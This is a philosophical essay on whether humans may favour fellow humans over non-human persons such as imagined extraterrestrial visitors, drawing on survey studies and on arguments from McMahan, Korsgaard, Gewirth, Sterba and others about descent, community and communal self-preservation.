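Much of the evidence about people's preference for humans comes from choices involving ordinary animals. In 2021, Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom reported two such studies with a total of 622 participants. They asked adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving people and saving dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. Almost all the adults chose to save one human over even a hundred dogs or pigs. The children favoured humans much less. They often saved several dogs over one person, and most of them chose ten pigs over one human.

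The difference suggests that people learn much of their preference as they grow up, but both groups were choosing between options that differed in more than species. As with the rabbit and the hen, an adult who saves the person may be responding to how much more a person loses by dying, without caring about species at all. A child who saves the dogs may love dogs, or may not know how much a dog's life differs from a person's. To find out whether species itself matters to people, a study has to hold other differences constant.

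*Humans First*, by Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, reports six online studies. The researchers recruited 2,217 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,919, after excluding people who failed checks of attention or understanding. In the first study, 250 participants considered cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees "with the exact same mental capacities". Each dilemma involved two patients with a fatal disease and enough medicine for one. When the human and the chimpanzee both had the higher of two levels of ability, 78% of participants favoured the human, 19% thought either choice equally right and 3% favoured the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee was more able, 66% still favoured the human.

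In the second study, 253 participants considered imaginary chimpanzees with human or superhuman abilities. Across the choices between patients with equal abilities, 70% favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the greater abilities, this fell to 53%, and 29% favoured the chimpanzee. People's choices clearly depended on ability, but they also depended on species.

Because people are used to thinking of chimpanzees as animals, the researchers invented two extraterrestrial species for another study, the Atlans and the Bredlans, with minds as advanced as ours. They also varied the species of the rescuer. About half of the 214 participants judged what a human rescuer should do and the rest judged what an Atlan should do, which makes the study almost the same as the ferry case.

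| Who needs help | Rescuer | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Atlan | Human | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Human or Atlan | Atlan | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Human or Bredlan | Human | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Human or Bredlan | Atlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Human | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Atlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |

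The preference for humans persists when the other being is an equal, but it is no longer overwhelming. Only a small majority wanted a human rescuer to save a human before an Atlan, and when the alternative was a Bredlan, slightly more people preferred flipping a coin to saving the human first. If popularity creates a presumption in favour of humans, that presumption is strong when the other being is a monkey but weak when it is a person.

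The answers about the Atlan rescuer help separate partiality from a belief in higher human status. Two in five participants thought an Atlan should save a fellow Atlan before a human, as a consistent defender of partiality would allow. About one in seven thought the Atlan should save the human, which makes sense only if they thought humans were worth more or had some other reason to favour them. Caviola and colleagues conclude that both attitudes exist. More participants accepted humans favouring humans (56%) than Atlans favouring Atlans (40%), so some of the support for human partiality probably did not come from a belief that any species may favour its own.

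The last study tested willingness to harm as well as to help, using Atlans whose typical members had only basic mental capacities. On average across cases in which the human and the Atlan had equal abilities, 63% would help the human first, but only 35% would actively harm the Atlan to help the human. For monkeys the figures were 82% and 57%. Many people who would favor a human when giving aid evidently would not injure a non-human for a human's benefit, and Gewirth's negative rights would also forbid such an injury.

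These results call for some caution because the participants were Americans who answer surveys online for small payments, and because people who are told that an alien is as intelligent as a human may not quite believe it. The wording also matters, because participants said whom the rescuer *should* save, on a scale with a coin toss in the middle. Someone who thinks that the rower may save the man, but would do nothing wrong by tossing a coin, had no obvious answer and might have leaned towards the human or chosen the midpoint. The figures therefore cannot show how many people hold this view, which is the one the rower most needs to defend.

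## Are all humans bound by a relationship that justifies preference?

People who talk about "the human family" imply that the rower and the man are related in some way, although they have never met. If they are, she can give the visitor a better answer than "he's human". Williams thought she needed no relationship to justify her choice, but most defenders of partiality appeal to one.

The first condition for favouring one's own group is that its members share more than a property they happen to have in common. A suitable relationship would meet this condition, but to justify species partiality it would also have to include all humans and exclude the visitor. The main candidates are common descent, shared history, cooperation, mutual dependence and the habit of thinking of humanity as "we".

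### Somewhere between a parent and a race

McMahan accepts that some relationships, such as that between parent and child, clearly give people special reasons to help each other. Shared membership of the animal kingdom does not, in his view, and most liberals now regard shared race as a pernicious basis for loyalty. He thinks species is most like race. Two humans who have never met may share no values. Only biology necessarily connects them, and he doubts that this matters in itself.

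In a passage from *The Ethics of Killing*, quoted in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* (Grau 2015), McMahan allows that if the bare biological link between parent and child matters morally, the link between members of one species might matter too. But he gives the species link "only minimal moral significance". His earlier essay *Animals* (2000) indicates that this would change little. If humans are specially related to one another, they may have to treat severely impaired humans somewhat better than Martians would have to treat them, and so somewhat better than humans must treat animals with similar minds.

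When two lives are at stake, a very small advantage doesn't seem to justify choosing one over the other, even if everything else is equal. Suppose that by saving the man, the rower could also save his umbrella. The umbrella is worth something, and it is the only difference between the two rescues, yet few people would think it entitled her to leave the visitor with no chance of living. Her relationship to the man must therefore matter more than an umbrella if it is to justify her preference.

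### Common descent

All humans are literally related. Several philosophers have compared humanity to a family. One of them, Gerald Paske, thought that humans could favour each other as relatives do, as long as they violated nobody else's rights. *Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* examines this idea by counting the generations that separate two individuals through their most recent common ancestor. Siblings are two generations apart, one up to a parent and one down again, and first cousins are four. By a 1978 estimate, the most distantly related people alive are fiftieth cousins, or 102 generations apart. Every human is much further than that from any chimpanzee.

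Descent appeals to people who want to include all humans, because this tie doesn't depend on mental abilities. A newborn baby and a person with the most severe disability have human ancestors just as a professor does.

The difficulty is how much genealogical distance should matter. If closer relatives always have stronger claims, the reason to help weakens with every generation. On the simplest assumption, that doubling the distance halves the reason, a fiftieth cousin would have about one fifty-first of a brother's claim. The rower would also have more reason to save a tenth cousin than a fortieth cousin. Since her closer relatives would tend to belong to her own ethnic group, this view would support a mild ethnic preference, which most people who speak of the human family would not want to defend.

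Alternatively, there could be a cut-off, with equal reasons to help everyone inside it. A cut-off between the most distant human and the nearest animal would include all humans alive today, but it might not always follow the species boundary. If human populations lived apart for long enough, some humans could become too distant from others to count. It is also unclear why the cut-off should fall there, except that this gives the desired answer.

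*Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* rejects the argument from descent and points out that families usually share much more than ancestors. Parents commit themselves to their children, children may owe something to those who brought them up, and relatives often become close. Adoptive families can have these ties without shared ancestry. Most people would expect the rower to save a brother adopted as a baby over a biological half-brother she had never heard of. If ancestry alone counts for so little between siblings, it can hardly count for much between fiftieth cousins.

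### A shared history

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for a better basis for partiality than ancestry. They ask whether people could object to radical changes in human nature because it is *ours*, even if it is not especially good. Savulescu has also compared Williams's human prejudice with racism, so he had little reason to make the case for partiality look easy.

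Pugh and colleagues begin with the contrast between family and race. Common sense allows someone to save her drowning brother instead of two strangers, but not to save one person instead of two because he belongs to her race. Cottingham suggested in 1986 that a partiality is acceptable when it belongs in most plausible plans for human flourishing, and that racial partiality fails this test because people flourish better without it. Pugh and colleagues object that this makes the acceptability of racial partiality depend on circumstances. If racial discrimination did help people flourish, it would seem to pass Cottingham's test. They therefore consider relationships that are valuable for their own sake.

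They use two cases involving a burning building to separate the reasons. In the first, a permanently unconscious human lies in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial, who is a person, is trapped in another. They think that a rescuer with time to save only one must save the extraterrestrial. In the second case, which is almost the same as the ferry case, the human is also a person, and they find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human.

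Pugh and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in the biological and cultural history in which humans developed the capacities that make them persons. Chimpanzees share the earlier part of human history but not this part, and the extraterrestrial shares none of it. The explanation cannot be that persons matter more than other beings, because the human and the extraterrestrial are both persons. Pugh and colleagues also do not think that species membership matters in itself.

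This account permits very little preference for humans. The reasons it gives are "very weak", and they apply only once people have met their stricter duties to non-human persons. They could break a tie between the man and the visitor, but they would not justify helping a human whose need was much smaller than the visitor's, let alone infringing the visitor's rights.

Pugh and colleagues admit that their sketch needs more defence and that partiality for humanity may turn out to be speciesism by another name. The worry seems justified. They assume that the rescuer may choose the human and then look for an explanation, so anyone who would rather toss a coin has no reason to accept the one they offer. The history is also an odd thing for two strangers like the rower and the man to share. Their remote ancestors developed language, and most of those ancestors never met either. If it is enough to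 have ancestors who took part, the view is hard to distinguish from the argument from descent. If people must take part themselves, a visitor who has taught for years in the local school has contributed more to human culture than a baby has.

### A common life

Perhaps the important relationship is the life that humans share now. McMahan quotes two philosophers who think so. Eva Kittay, who writes about disability, argues that humans share a form of life, with its own hopes, fears and ways of knowing. Stephen Mulhall thinks that seeing someone as human means seeing a fellow creature whose body places them in a common life with language and culture. He includes people who can never take part, because all humans are vulnerable to the sort of misfortune that keeps them out.

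McMahan replies that the humans with the most severe impairments share neither language nor culture. If a more modest kind of participation is enough, some animals qualify too. A guide dog leads its owner safely through the streets, and the philosopher George Pitcher wrote a memoir about two dogs that he and his partner loved as "surrogate children". Rollin (2005), in *Reasonable partiality and animal ethics*, calls the bond with such animals *philia*, the Greek word for friendship, and argues that for now they are the only animals people can treat with unrestricted moral concern. McMahan also thinks Mulhall's appeal to misfortune doesn't restore the boundary between humans and animals, because if sharing a life is what matters, it should make no difference why someone doesn't share it.

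Humans also share more of a common life with some people than with others. McMahan imagines a group of hunter-gatherers whose language, culture and ways of knowing are utterly alien to him. If people's claims on one another grow with what they share, he owes these strangers less than he owes people more like him, a result few defenders of common humanity would welcome.

Grau thinks McMahan looks for the wrong thing, because a disabled person belongs to a kind whose members typically share language and culture, and belonging to it can matter even for someone who has neither. Kumar makes a related point in *Permissible Killing*. Many of the seeds he sows in his garden never sprout, but growing into a plant is still part of such a seed's normal life, however rarely it happens. Similarly, he suggests, belonging to a species whose members normally develop reason may be enough for respect. But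 Kumar denies that this gives humans a higher status than other animals. His argument would extend protection to more humans and, for the same reason, to the visitor's children, but it wouldn't give the rower a reason to prefer the man.

Cooperation and mutual dependence are more definite relationships than sharing a form of life. The rower relies on strangers who grow her food, mend the power lines and prevent diseases from spreading, and some of them rely on her. She plausibly owes something to the people who keep these arrangements going. But she has no such ties to people on an isolated island who have never traded with anyone, while she does depend on a visitor who maintains the harbour lights that keep her boat off the rocks. If cooperation creates a special duty, she owes it to the visitor and not to the islanders.

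### Thinking of humanity as "we"

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard describes a bond that could unite people who never meet or trade. She takes up what Ludwig Feuerbach and Karl Marx called species-being, the human tendency to identify with the species as a whole and think of it as "we". A stray dog may join a pack, but in her view it does not think of all dogs as "we". Humans ask whether *we* will ever cure cancer or reach other stars, and they see their own lives as part of a longer human story.

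Korsgaard connects this with how people value themselves. Humans judge themselves as good or bad parents, teachers and friends, and they find value in contributing to human life that will continue after them. If humanity were about to end, much research, art and building would lose its point.

She also connects species-being with rights, through an argument that she takes from Kant:

1. A right is a claim that its holder may enforce.
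2. Nobody is obliged to respect another person's rights without some assurance that the other will respect theirs.
3. Only a political authority can give everyone this assurance, so anyone who claims a right is committed to having such an authority.
4. The earth is round, so every territory eventually borders on every other. Whoever claims a right claims it against all the earth's rightful inhabitants.
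5. Whoever claims a right is therefore committed to some kind of world government or federation, through which humanity could act as one agent.

The second step conflicts with Gewirth's theory, and many people would dispute it because it seems wrong to enslave someone even if he has promised nothing in return. But a common project is a much richer bond than ancestry. It depends on what people do and value, and it gives the rower a reason to care about humans on the other side of the world.

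McMahan doubts that humanity can inspire such loyalty. He argues that a nation gives its members security and self-esteem, whereas being human sets nobody apart and so does not engage their pride. Grau answers that people constantly appeal to humanity, for example when they tell a nationalist, "But we are all human beings!" This is a good answer, but the appeal works by including people the nationalist had left out, so using it against the visitor would reverse its purpose.

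Nothing obvious limits Korsgaard's argument to the human species either. Its fourth step concerns inhabitants of the earth who claim rights against one another, and Kant assumed they would all be human. If the visitor settled in the rower's town, it and its neighbours would claim rights against one another, so all of them would be committed to a common authority. The visitor might also help to cure cancer, and people could then include it when they said "we".

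Korsgaard also does not use species-being to justify saving humans first. She thinks it has a dark side, because humans have identified with their own species while treating other animals with unrelenting cruelty.

### Does the preference do more harm than good?

Even if no bond among all humans matters in itself, a habit of favouring humans might be worth keeping for its effects. People who feel kinship with every human may take better care of those least able to look after themselves.

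In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan answers this defence by comparing species partiality with nationalism. Members of a nation often do more for one another than impartial morality requires, but they may sustain their solidarity by despising other nations. He cites the atrocities in the former Yugoslavia as a result. Humans are mostly indifferent to animals rather than hostile, but he thinks that indifference combined with self-interest is enough to keep factory farms running. He concludes that the bad effects of species partiality greatly outweigh the good, because relatively few severely impaired people benefit while a vast number of animals suffer.

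Grau replies that speciesists like him do not think their view justifies most of these harms. That may be true, but McMahan is concerned with what the attitude causes, which its defenders may not approve of. McMahan's causal claim is the weaker part of his case, because people might go on buying cheap meat even if they felt no special kinship with disabled humans.

The comparison with nationalism is more worrying for the visitor. Being human does not set people apart now, partly because everyone they recognise as an equal is human. If visitors arrived in large numbers, being human would set people apart, and some people could come to sustain that identity through contempt for the visitors.

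### Equal status, different treatment

Philosophers who give humans and other animals equal moral status can still defend treating them differently in many situations, for instance by appealing to particular relationships. As Clare Palmer points out, an owner must feed her dog but need not feed a coyote with similar abilities, because she has a history with the dog and it depends on her.

Another way to defend stricter legal protection for humans is to separate ethics from law. Infidelity may be wrong even if the state has no business forbidding it. Similarly, some experiments on animals may be wrong even though a state could not legitimately ban them without its citizens' authority. Citizens may have authorised stricter protection for human subjects, in which case the law can treat humans and animals differently without ranking one above the other.

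A third defence is that people know other humans better than they know animals. In a lifeboat, for instance, someone might reasonably assume that a human stranger has plans for the future but be unsure whether an unfamiliar animal does.

These arguments justify a good deal of ordinary practice, but they don't give the rower a reason to prefer the man. She has no more history with him than with the visitor, and she understands them equally well. She isn't making a law, and if she were, the visitor could presumably be a citizen, since it can form its own idea of a good life. Species is often a rough guide to closeness, citizenship or what people can know when we compare humans with animals, but not when we compare the man with the visitor.

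### The stranger and the colleague

In this invented case, ancestry and community favour different people. The rower has one dose of a medicine and can get it in time to either of two people who will die without it. One is a human on a distant planet whose ancestors left the earth two thousand years ago and broke off contact. The other belongs to the visitor's species and has worked with the rower at the harbour office for twelve years. This colleague pays taxes, serves in the lifeboat crew and once sat up all night with the rower's sick daughter.

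| Possible bond | Human stranger | Non-human colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestors | Yes | No |
| Early human history | Yes, through his ancestors | No |
| Recent shared history | None for two thousand years | Twelve years in the same town |
| Cooperation | No | Yes |
| Mutual dependence | No | Yes |
| Shared institutions | No | Yes |
| Thinking of each other as "we" | Only as fellow humans | As colleagues and neighbours |

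Only common ancestry and early human history clearly favour the stranger, and these bonds give the weakest reasons for preference. Most people would probably allow the rower to save her colleague, and many would think it a betrayal to send the medicine away.

Friendship explains much of that reaction. If the non-human were instead a neighbour she had never met, the case for the neighbour would be weaker, but the two of them would still pay for the same hospital, obey the same laws and depend on the same lifeboat. Gewirth thought that citizens could give priority to a state that protected their rights, and this state protects the neighbour's rights as well as hers but does nothing for the man on the distant planet.

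A defender of species partiality could say that common descent still matters, and that other bonds merely outweigh it here. This may be right, but it would give the rower a reason only when nothing else connected her to either survivor, and that reason might be no stronger than the umbrella. People may feel that humanity itself creates the bond because belonging to the same species has so far coincided with other bonds. Everyone's fellow citizens have been human, so nobody has had to find out whether they were loyal to a community or to a species.

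At the ferry, the rower may therefore have some reason to save whichever survivor lives in her town first. That could be the man, if the visitor arrived yesterday, or the visitor, if the man is a tourist.

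## When would a community's survival justify putting humans first?

The rower's town will carry on whichever survivor she saves. But if a town is running out of water or facing an invasion, its people may die if it shares its water or fails to defend itself. If everyone in the town is human, putting the town first also means putting humans first. Some people who would toss a coin to decide whom to save at the ferry would probably accept putting humans first in these cases.

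Communal self-preservation means action that a community needs to survive or to keep securing its members' basic goods, such as life, health and physical integrity. The phrase is descriptive and does not name an established doctrine. Anyone defending the idea must rely partly on Gewirth's theory and partly on steps that go beyond it.

### From one person to a town

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
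| 1. Nobody has to give up a basic good to secure an equal good for someone else. | Gewirth's limit on aid |
| 2. People may use force to stop an aggressor from violating their own rights or someone else's. | Gewirth's rule about aggressors |
| 3. People secure their basic goods largely through communities, which may give their members some priority. | Gewirth's defence of states that protect rights |
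| 4. If such a community fails, its members will lose basic goods that nobody else will secure for them. | Reconstruction |
| 5. Members may therefore keep what their community needs to survive, even if outsiders need it equally, and may defend it together. | Reconstruction |
| 6. If all the members are human, they may to that extent put humans first. | Follows from step 5 |

Gewirth justified loyalty to a state on the grounds that it protects each citizen's rights. Bauhn's argument in *Levels Of Reasoning And Their Impact On Universalism And Particularism In Ethics* goes further and supports step 3. He argues that universal rights themselves require that such a state survive, because its people would have no protection without it.

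Step 4 is a factual claim, and it is often false. When a mining village closes, its residents may move to the next town and be safer there. They lose their neighbours and perhaps a dialect, but not their lives or health.

Step 5 is the least secure. A woman with just enough water to live on may keep it. Suppose instead that she has plenty, sits on the town council, and votes to refuse water to outsiders who will die without it. Her own life isn't at stake, so the limit on aid doesn't directly cover her. She can say she is acting for neighbours who would die if the town gave the water away, much as a mother acts for her son. The neighbours rely on the town's supply, and she has accepted responsibility for it. This seems a good enough reason, but it depends on her role on the council and the neighbours' reliance on the supply, so she would owe the same protection to a non-human who lived in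 the town.

On this argument, saving the town matters because of what would happen to the people in it, not because the town has a life of its own. The PGC bases rights directly on what persons need in order to act. In his replies to critics, Gewirth contrasted it with utilitarian and idealist theories, which derive people's rights from duties to the social whole.

### Which right gives way

Rights conflict even within one town. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three criteria that Gewirth used to settle such conflicts. One allows institutions that protect rights to restrict people's freedom. The other two are more relevant to a community's self-preservation.

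The first of these concerns aggressors. A man who attacks his neighbour denies her the rights he must claim for himself, and others may interfere with his rights to prevent or correct this inconsistency. They may use only as much force as they need to protect her, so nobody may shoot him if shouting will drive him away.

The other is Gewirth's ranking of goods by how necessary they are for action, which puts a drowning child's life before a rescuer's clothes. It also explains why a state may tax rich people to pay for poor people's basic healthcare. Poor people's right to health outranks rich people's right to untouched wealth. That would be true even if there were only one poor person, so the justification doesn't depend on the poor outnumbering the rich, as they usually do.

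The ranking settles many conflicts between species without reference to species. If a human village wants water for its tennis courts and its non-human neighbours need it to drink, the neighbours come first. If the neighbours want it for recreation and the humans need it to drink, the humans come first. But when both groups need the same water to stay alive, their rights rank equally and the criterion doesn't settle the conflict. Step 5 applies mainly to such cases, and it permits the people who hold the water to keep it.

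### Three principles for dealing with other species

The environmental philosopher James Sterba has worked out a similar permission for humans dealing with animals and plants. Sterba (1994), in *Reconciling Anthropocentric and Nonanthropocentric Environmental Ethics*, asks what humans may do if no species is superior to any other. He thinks that treating all species as equals still allows some preference for humans, just as treating all humans as equals still allows people some preference for themselves. He proposes three principles:

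- **Human defence:** people may defend themselves and other humans against harmful aggression, even if they must kill or harm animals or plants.
- **Human preservation:** people may do what is necessary to meet their own basic needs or those of other humans, even if this means aggressing against the basic needs of animals and plants.
- **Disproportionality:** people may not aggress against the basic needs of animals and plants to meet nonbasic or luxury needs.

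A farmer may therefore kill a rabid dog, and a family with nothing else to eat may kill a deer, but nobody may destroy deer habitat to build a second golf course.

Sterba defends human preservation partly by arguing that humans would soon die out if they always put other species' needs first, and he sees no reason to think that morality requires this. He also argues that humans would have to sacrifice their basic needs for other species only if those species made similar sacrifices for humans, which they don't. This appeal to reciprocity is slightly odd, since a lion can hardly be at fault for failing to make sacrifices. But it no longer excuses humans if another species does make them, for example if the visitor's people ration their own water in a drought so that humans can drink.

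It would be a mistake to apply all three principles to non-human persons by replacing "animals and plants" with "visitors". Sterba says that defence and disproportionality have strict counterparts in ethics between humans, but that preservation does not. A family may feed itself while people elsewhere go hungry, but it may not attack them for their food. If the preservation principle covered humans too, it would allow cannibalism whenever someone was hungry enough. The nearest exception Sterba finds is a fight for the last place in a lifeboat when nobody has a prior right to that place.

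The visitor belongs on the human side of this division. Humans need to eat some living things, but they don't need to eat persons, and the visitor can keep agreements and share burdens. Sterba's paper is about animals and plants, so this extension to non-human persons is not his. If it is right, members of a human community may in some circumstances withhold necessities from non-human persons so that the community survives, but they may not seize necessities from those persons.

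### The alien rulers

Near the end of *The Human Prejudice*, Williams imagines intelligent aliens arriving on earth. If they have come to destroy humans, he thinks the case is ethically easy, because people will defend themselves. He thinks it would be crazy to debate the aliens' rights if they proposed to eat us. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that he defended himself, not his right, against a tiger attacking him.

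Williams then makes the aliens benevolent. They are reasonable and fairly good-looking, and they have been much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to manage humanity and painlessly remove its prejudices and some of its cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, while others organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity".

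According to Williams, the resisters appeal to an ethical idea people already have, loyalty to their species. People have never needed to spell it out because no other animal on earth can be moved by loyalty to *its* species in the same way. He then imagines that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know human history well, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He thinks a moralist who relies only on principles she shares with the aliens might have to agree. If she hesitated, she could not rule out that her reluctance was one more prejudice. The only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

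Peter Singer replied that he was on the side that does what is right, even in the far-fetched case that this required removing humanity. Savulescu said that self-interest could justify resistance. Grau objects that Savulescu has changed the subject, because Williams was asking whether a universal *morality* could justify resistance without appealing to species.

Gewirth's theory can justify human resistance without favoring humans as a species. Aliens who kill peaceful humans violate their generic rights, and the aliens' wisdom gives them no extra rights. Managing people painlessly also violates these rights if it replaces their informed and unforced choices without their consent. Humans may therefore resist, and so might a non-human who lived among them and faced the same treatment. Williams's dilemma is difficult for someone who judges acts by the total good they produce, since the aliens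 may be right about the total. It is much less difficult for a theory that gives each person rights against being sacrificed for that total.

The same answer can count against humans. If the aliens intervened because humans kept attacking their neighbours, the aliens could use whatever force was needed to stop the aggression. Anyone who accepted universal rights would have to side with the neighbours, at least until the attacks stopped. Human resisters could use the slogan "Defend humanity" in both cases, so it doesn't show whether they are in the right.

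Williams notices that critical people tend to dislike group loyalty in dominant groups and to favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He calls it a good question why, but doesn't answer it. One possible answer is communal self-preservation. A persecuted minority may need solidarity to keep its members alive and free, whereas a dominant group can use it merely to keep its advantages. If so, the threat explains much of why loyalty seems admirable in the alien story. The loyalty may remain after the threat has gone, but it is then harder to justify.

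### Four conditions

The permission in step 5 needs limits, or any group could invoke it whenever sharing became inconvenient. Four conditions seem necessary:

1. **A real threat to basic goods.** Without the action, the community would fail or could no longer protect its members' lives, health or physical integrity.
2. **Necessity.** No less harmful action would do.
3. **Proportion.** The harm to outsiders is not out of scale with the harm the community avoids.
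4. **The same permission for the other side.** Outsiders in the same position may act in the same way.

The first condition has borderline cases. A town loses something whenever a resident drowns, but it can still protect everyone else. If a tenth of its residents have no water, it has largely stopped doing its job. There is no sharp line between these cases, but a fall in house prices, a change in the local accent or the loss of a majority on the council clearly doesn't meet the condition.

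Necessity applies to what a community did before the emergency as well as what it does during it. Sterba notes that people have a strong obligation to prevent lifeboat cases from arising. A town that spent its reservoir money on a stadium cannot treat the resulting water shortage as pure bad luck, even though its children still need water. Necessity also favours the least violent solution. Williams mentions that humans and aliens who could not live together might agree to keep their distance and not attack each other. Neither side may fight if such an agreement would work.

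Requiring defensive force to be proportionate is partly an addition to Gewirth's theory. His rule against aggressors, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, limits defensive force to what is necessary and requires proportion only in punishment. A necessity limit alone could allow someone to shoot a tomato thief if nothing else would stop him. The ranking of goods gives a reason not to shoot, since life is far more necessary for action than tomatoes are. Sterba's principle of human defence allows people to kill animals that damage their property, but he observes that victims of human aggression can sometimes put up with it and obtain compensation later. The visitor could also pay compensation.

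The fourth condition is a useful check on the others, because people judge emergencies more carefully when they imagine somebody else declaring one. Sterba discusses the creatures in the film *Alien*, which grow inside living hosts, feed on them, and kill them by bursting out of their chests. He argues that humans may kill such creatures in self-defence while still regarding them as valuable in themselves. Suppose the creatures were persons. If the survival of a species justified killing innocent outsiders, they would be permitted to use humans as hosts. Few defenders of human survival would accept that, and those who reject it should not claim the same permission for humans.

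### An attacker, a rival and a successor

Three very different things can threaten a human community's future, and the conditions apply differently to each. People often call other species a "threat to human survival" without saying what those species would do.

If non-humans try to kill, enslave or rob humans who have not wronged them, humans may use necessary and proportionate force, as they may against human attackers. The case is harder when the attacker is not to blame. A delirious non-human visitor, for example, might fire a gun at a crowd without knowing what it was doing. Most people think that someone may stop it, by force if necessary, but they expect her to take greater risks to avoid killing it than she would to avoid killing a murderer.

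An innocent rival merely needs what the humans need. Two villages may draw on the same shrinking lake without either having done anything wrong. Neither has to give up water that its own people need to live, but neither may treat the other as an enemy for needing it too. If nobody has a prior right to the water, a lottery or a fair division is better than a fight, which would give the water to the stronger side and probably lead to bloodshed.

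Suppose non-human visitors settle among humans, obey the laws and have more children than humans do. Over three centuries the human population dwindles until the last few humans die in old age, well cared for by their non-human neighbours. The human species has ended, but nobody has lost a basic good through anyone's action, and no agent had a right to the species' continuation.

Many people would still find this terribly sad, and their sadness isn't foolish. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do matters to them partly because they expect human life to go on after them. People who want it to go on may have more children, teach them old songs and persuade others to do the same, but they may not sterilise the visitors or drive them out. Sterba is right that humans have no duty to bring about their own extinction, but it doesn't follow that they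 may violate other people's rights to avoid it.

The alien managers resemble successors because they are peaceful and polite. But they intend to change people who have not agreed to change, which makes them closer to attackers.

### Can a community do what its members may not?

Step 5 treats a community's permission as the sum of what its members may do for themselves and one another. The American political theorist Michael Walzer thought that communities may sometimes do more. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he borrowed Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that is both imminent and monstrous, such as a Nazi victory in Europe. Soldiers must not normally attack civilians, but Walzer argued, with obvious unease, that Britain could have been justified in bombing German cities early in the war, when it stood almost alone and had no other effective weapon. He condemned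 the bombing that continued after the danger had eased, which caused most of the German civilian deaths from the raids.

Walzer thought that a nation could kill innocent people to save itself, but that a private person could not. He admitted that he was not sure how to explain the difference without giving communal life a kind of transcendence that he didn't believe it had. He considered whether the difference was just that a nation has more lives to lose, but this would allow large nations to do things that small ones could not, and he doubted that this was right. In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", he put more weight on a community's continuity across generations, while insisting that leaders who override innocent people's rights are still guilty of a wrong.

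Gewirth's theory does not allow this extension. In his best-known example, terrorists threaten to use nuclear weapons on a city unless Abrams, a lawyer who lives there, publicly tortures his mother to death. Gewirth argued that Abrams must refuse, even though thousands may die. If the terrorists then attack, their free choice comes between his refusal and the deaths, so they, not Abrams, are responsible for the deaths. Gewirth concluded that every innocent person has an absolute right not to be tortured to death, whatever anyone threatens.

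This is very demanding, and some readers will take it as evidence against Gewirth. It also requires another agent to blame, and in a drought there may be none. If a town refuses to steal its neighbours' water and its own people die, nobody's intervening action relieves the town of responsibility. The defence must then be that the town violated no one's rights by leaving the water alone, but would have killed its neighbours by taking it. I think most people accept that distinction when a mother must decide whether to take another child's food for her own. They become less sure of it as the number of victims grows.

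In *War and Self-Defense* (2002), David Rodin argued that a nation's right to defend itself does not follow from a person's right to do so. One way to derive the national right is to treat national defence as many people defending their own lives at once. Rodin answered with the case of a bloodless invasion, in which the invaders want only to take over the government and will kill nobody unless somebody resists. Nobody there needs to fight to save lives, yet international law allows the nation to fight. Another way is to claim that a nation has a common life, which it may defend as a person defends her own life. Rodin doubted that a state's borders mark out a common life of the right kind, or that every state's common life is worth killing for.

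Step 5 is an argument of the first sort, so Rodin's bloodless invasion example applies to it. A defender can reply that conquest threatens freedom as well as life, and that Gewirth counted freedom among the generic rights. This reply succeeds if the invaders plan to enslave people, since slaves lose nearly all control over their own actions. It probably doesn't justify killing invaders who plan only to replace the flag, the anthem and a few ministers. Many takeovers fall between these cases, and people may have good reason to distrust an invader's promise of restraint.

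The resulting permission is narrower than the one most states claim. This doesn't refute the argument, because ordinary ideas about national defence may be too permissive. But anyone who defends humanity by analogy with defending a nation should expect to face Rodin's problem too. Humanity has no government to overthrow and no single common life, so the analogy is weaker for a species than for a state.

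### Nine hundred humans and a hundred others

In an invented example, two neighbouring villages share a reservoir, and by long-standing agreement every resident has an equal right to its water. One village has 900 humans and the other has 100 non-human persons. Each resident needs 4 litres a day to live.

| Daily supply | Equal share | What the humans may do |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 litres | 20 litres | Use their share as they like |
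| 10,000 litres | 10 litres | Use their share, but take nothing from the others |
| 4,000 litres | 4 litres | Keep their share, since giving any of it up would be fatal |
| 3,600 litres | 3.6 litres | Agree on a fair way to choose who goes without |

If the supply is 10,000 litres and the humans take all of it, they gain about 1.1 litres each, perhaps enough to water some beans, and a hundred people die. Gewirth's ranking and the human counterpart of Sterba's principle of disproportionality both forbid this.

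At 3,600 litres there is enough water for 900 people, which is the number of humans. If the humans take everything, they all live and all the others die. A lottery in which everyone has nine chances in ten would leave about 810 humans and 90 non-humans alive. A hundred people die either way. The lottery would badly hurt the human village, but about 810 of its members would live, so the village does not need to take everything to survive. The humans also may not seize water to which the others have an equal right.

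If the supply fell further, to 3,000 litres, 750 people could live, and a lottery would leave about 675 humans and 75 non-humans. If a village needs 80 people to run its clinic and repair its pump, the non-human village would collapse and the human village would not. If a community's survival justified giving anyone extra water, it would therefore be the 100 non-humans, not the 900 humans. Small communities are usually the ones in danger, which people tend to forget when they appeal to survival on behalf of a large human population. The humans could avoid the problem by taking in the 75 survivors, and neither village could then claim priority on grounds of necessity.

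The answers change if each village owns a separate tank. Suppose the humans' tank supplies 3,600 litres a day, exactly what they need, and the other village's tank cracks. Saving the hundred would take 400 litres a day, which is what a hundred humans need to live. The human council may refuse, even if none of its members would be among the hundred humans who would die if it agreed. If the tank supplied 3,800 litres, the council would have to send the spare 200, which would save fifty lives.

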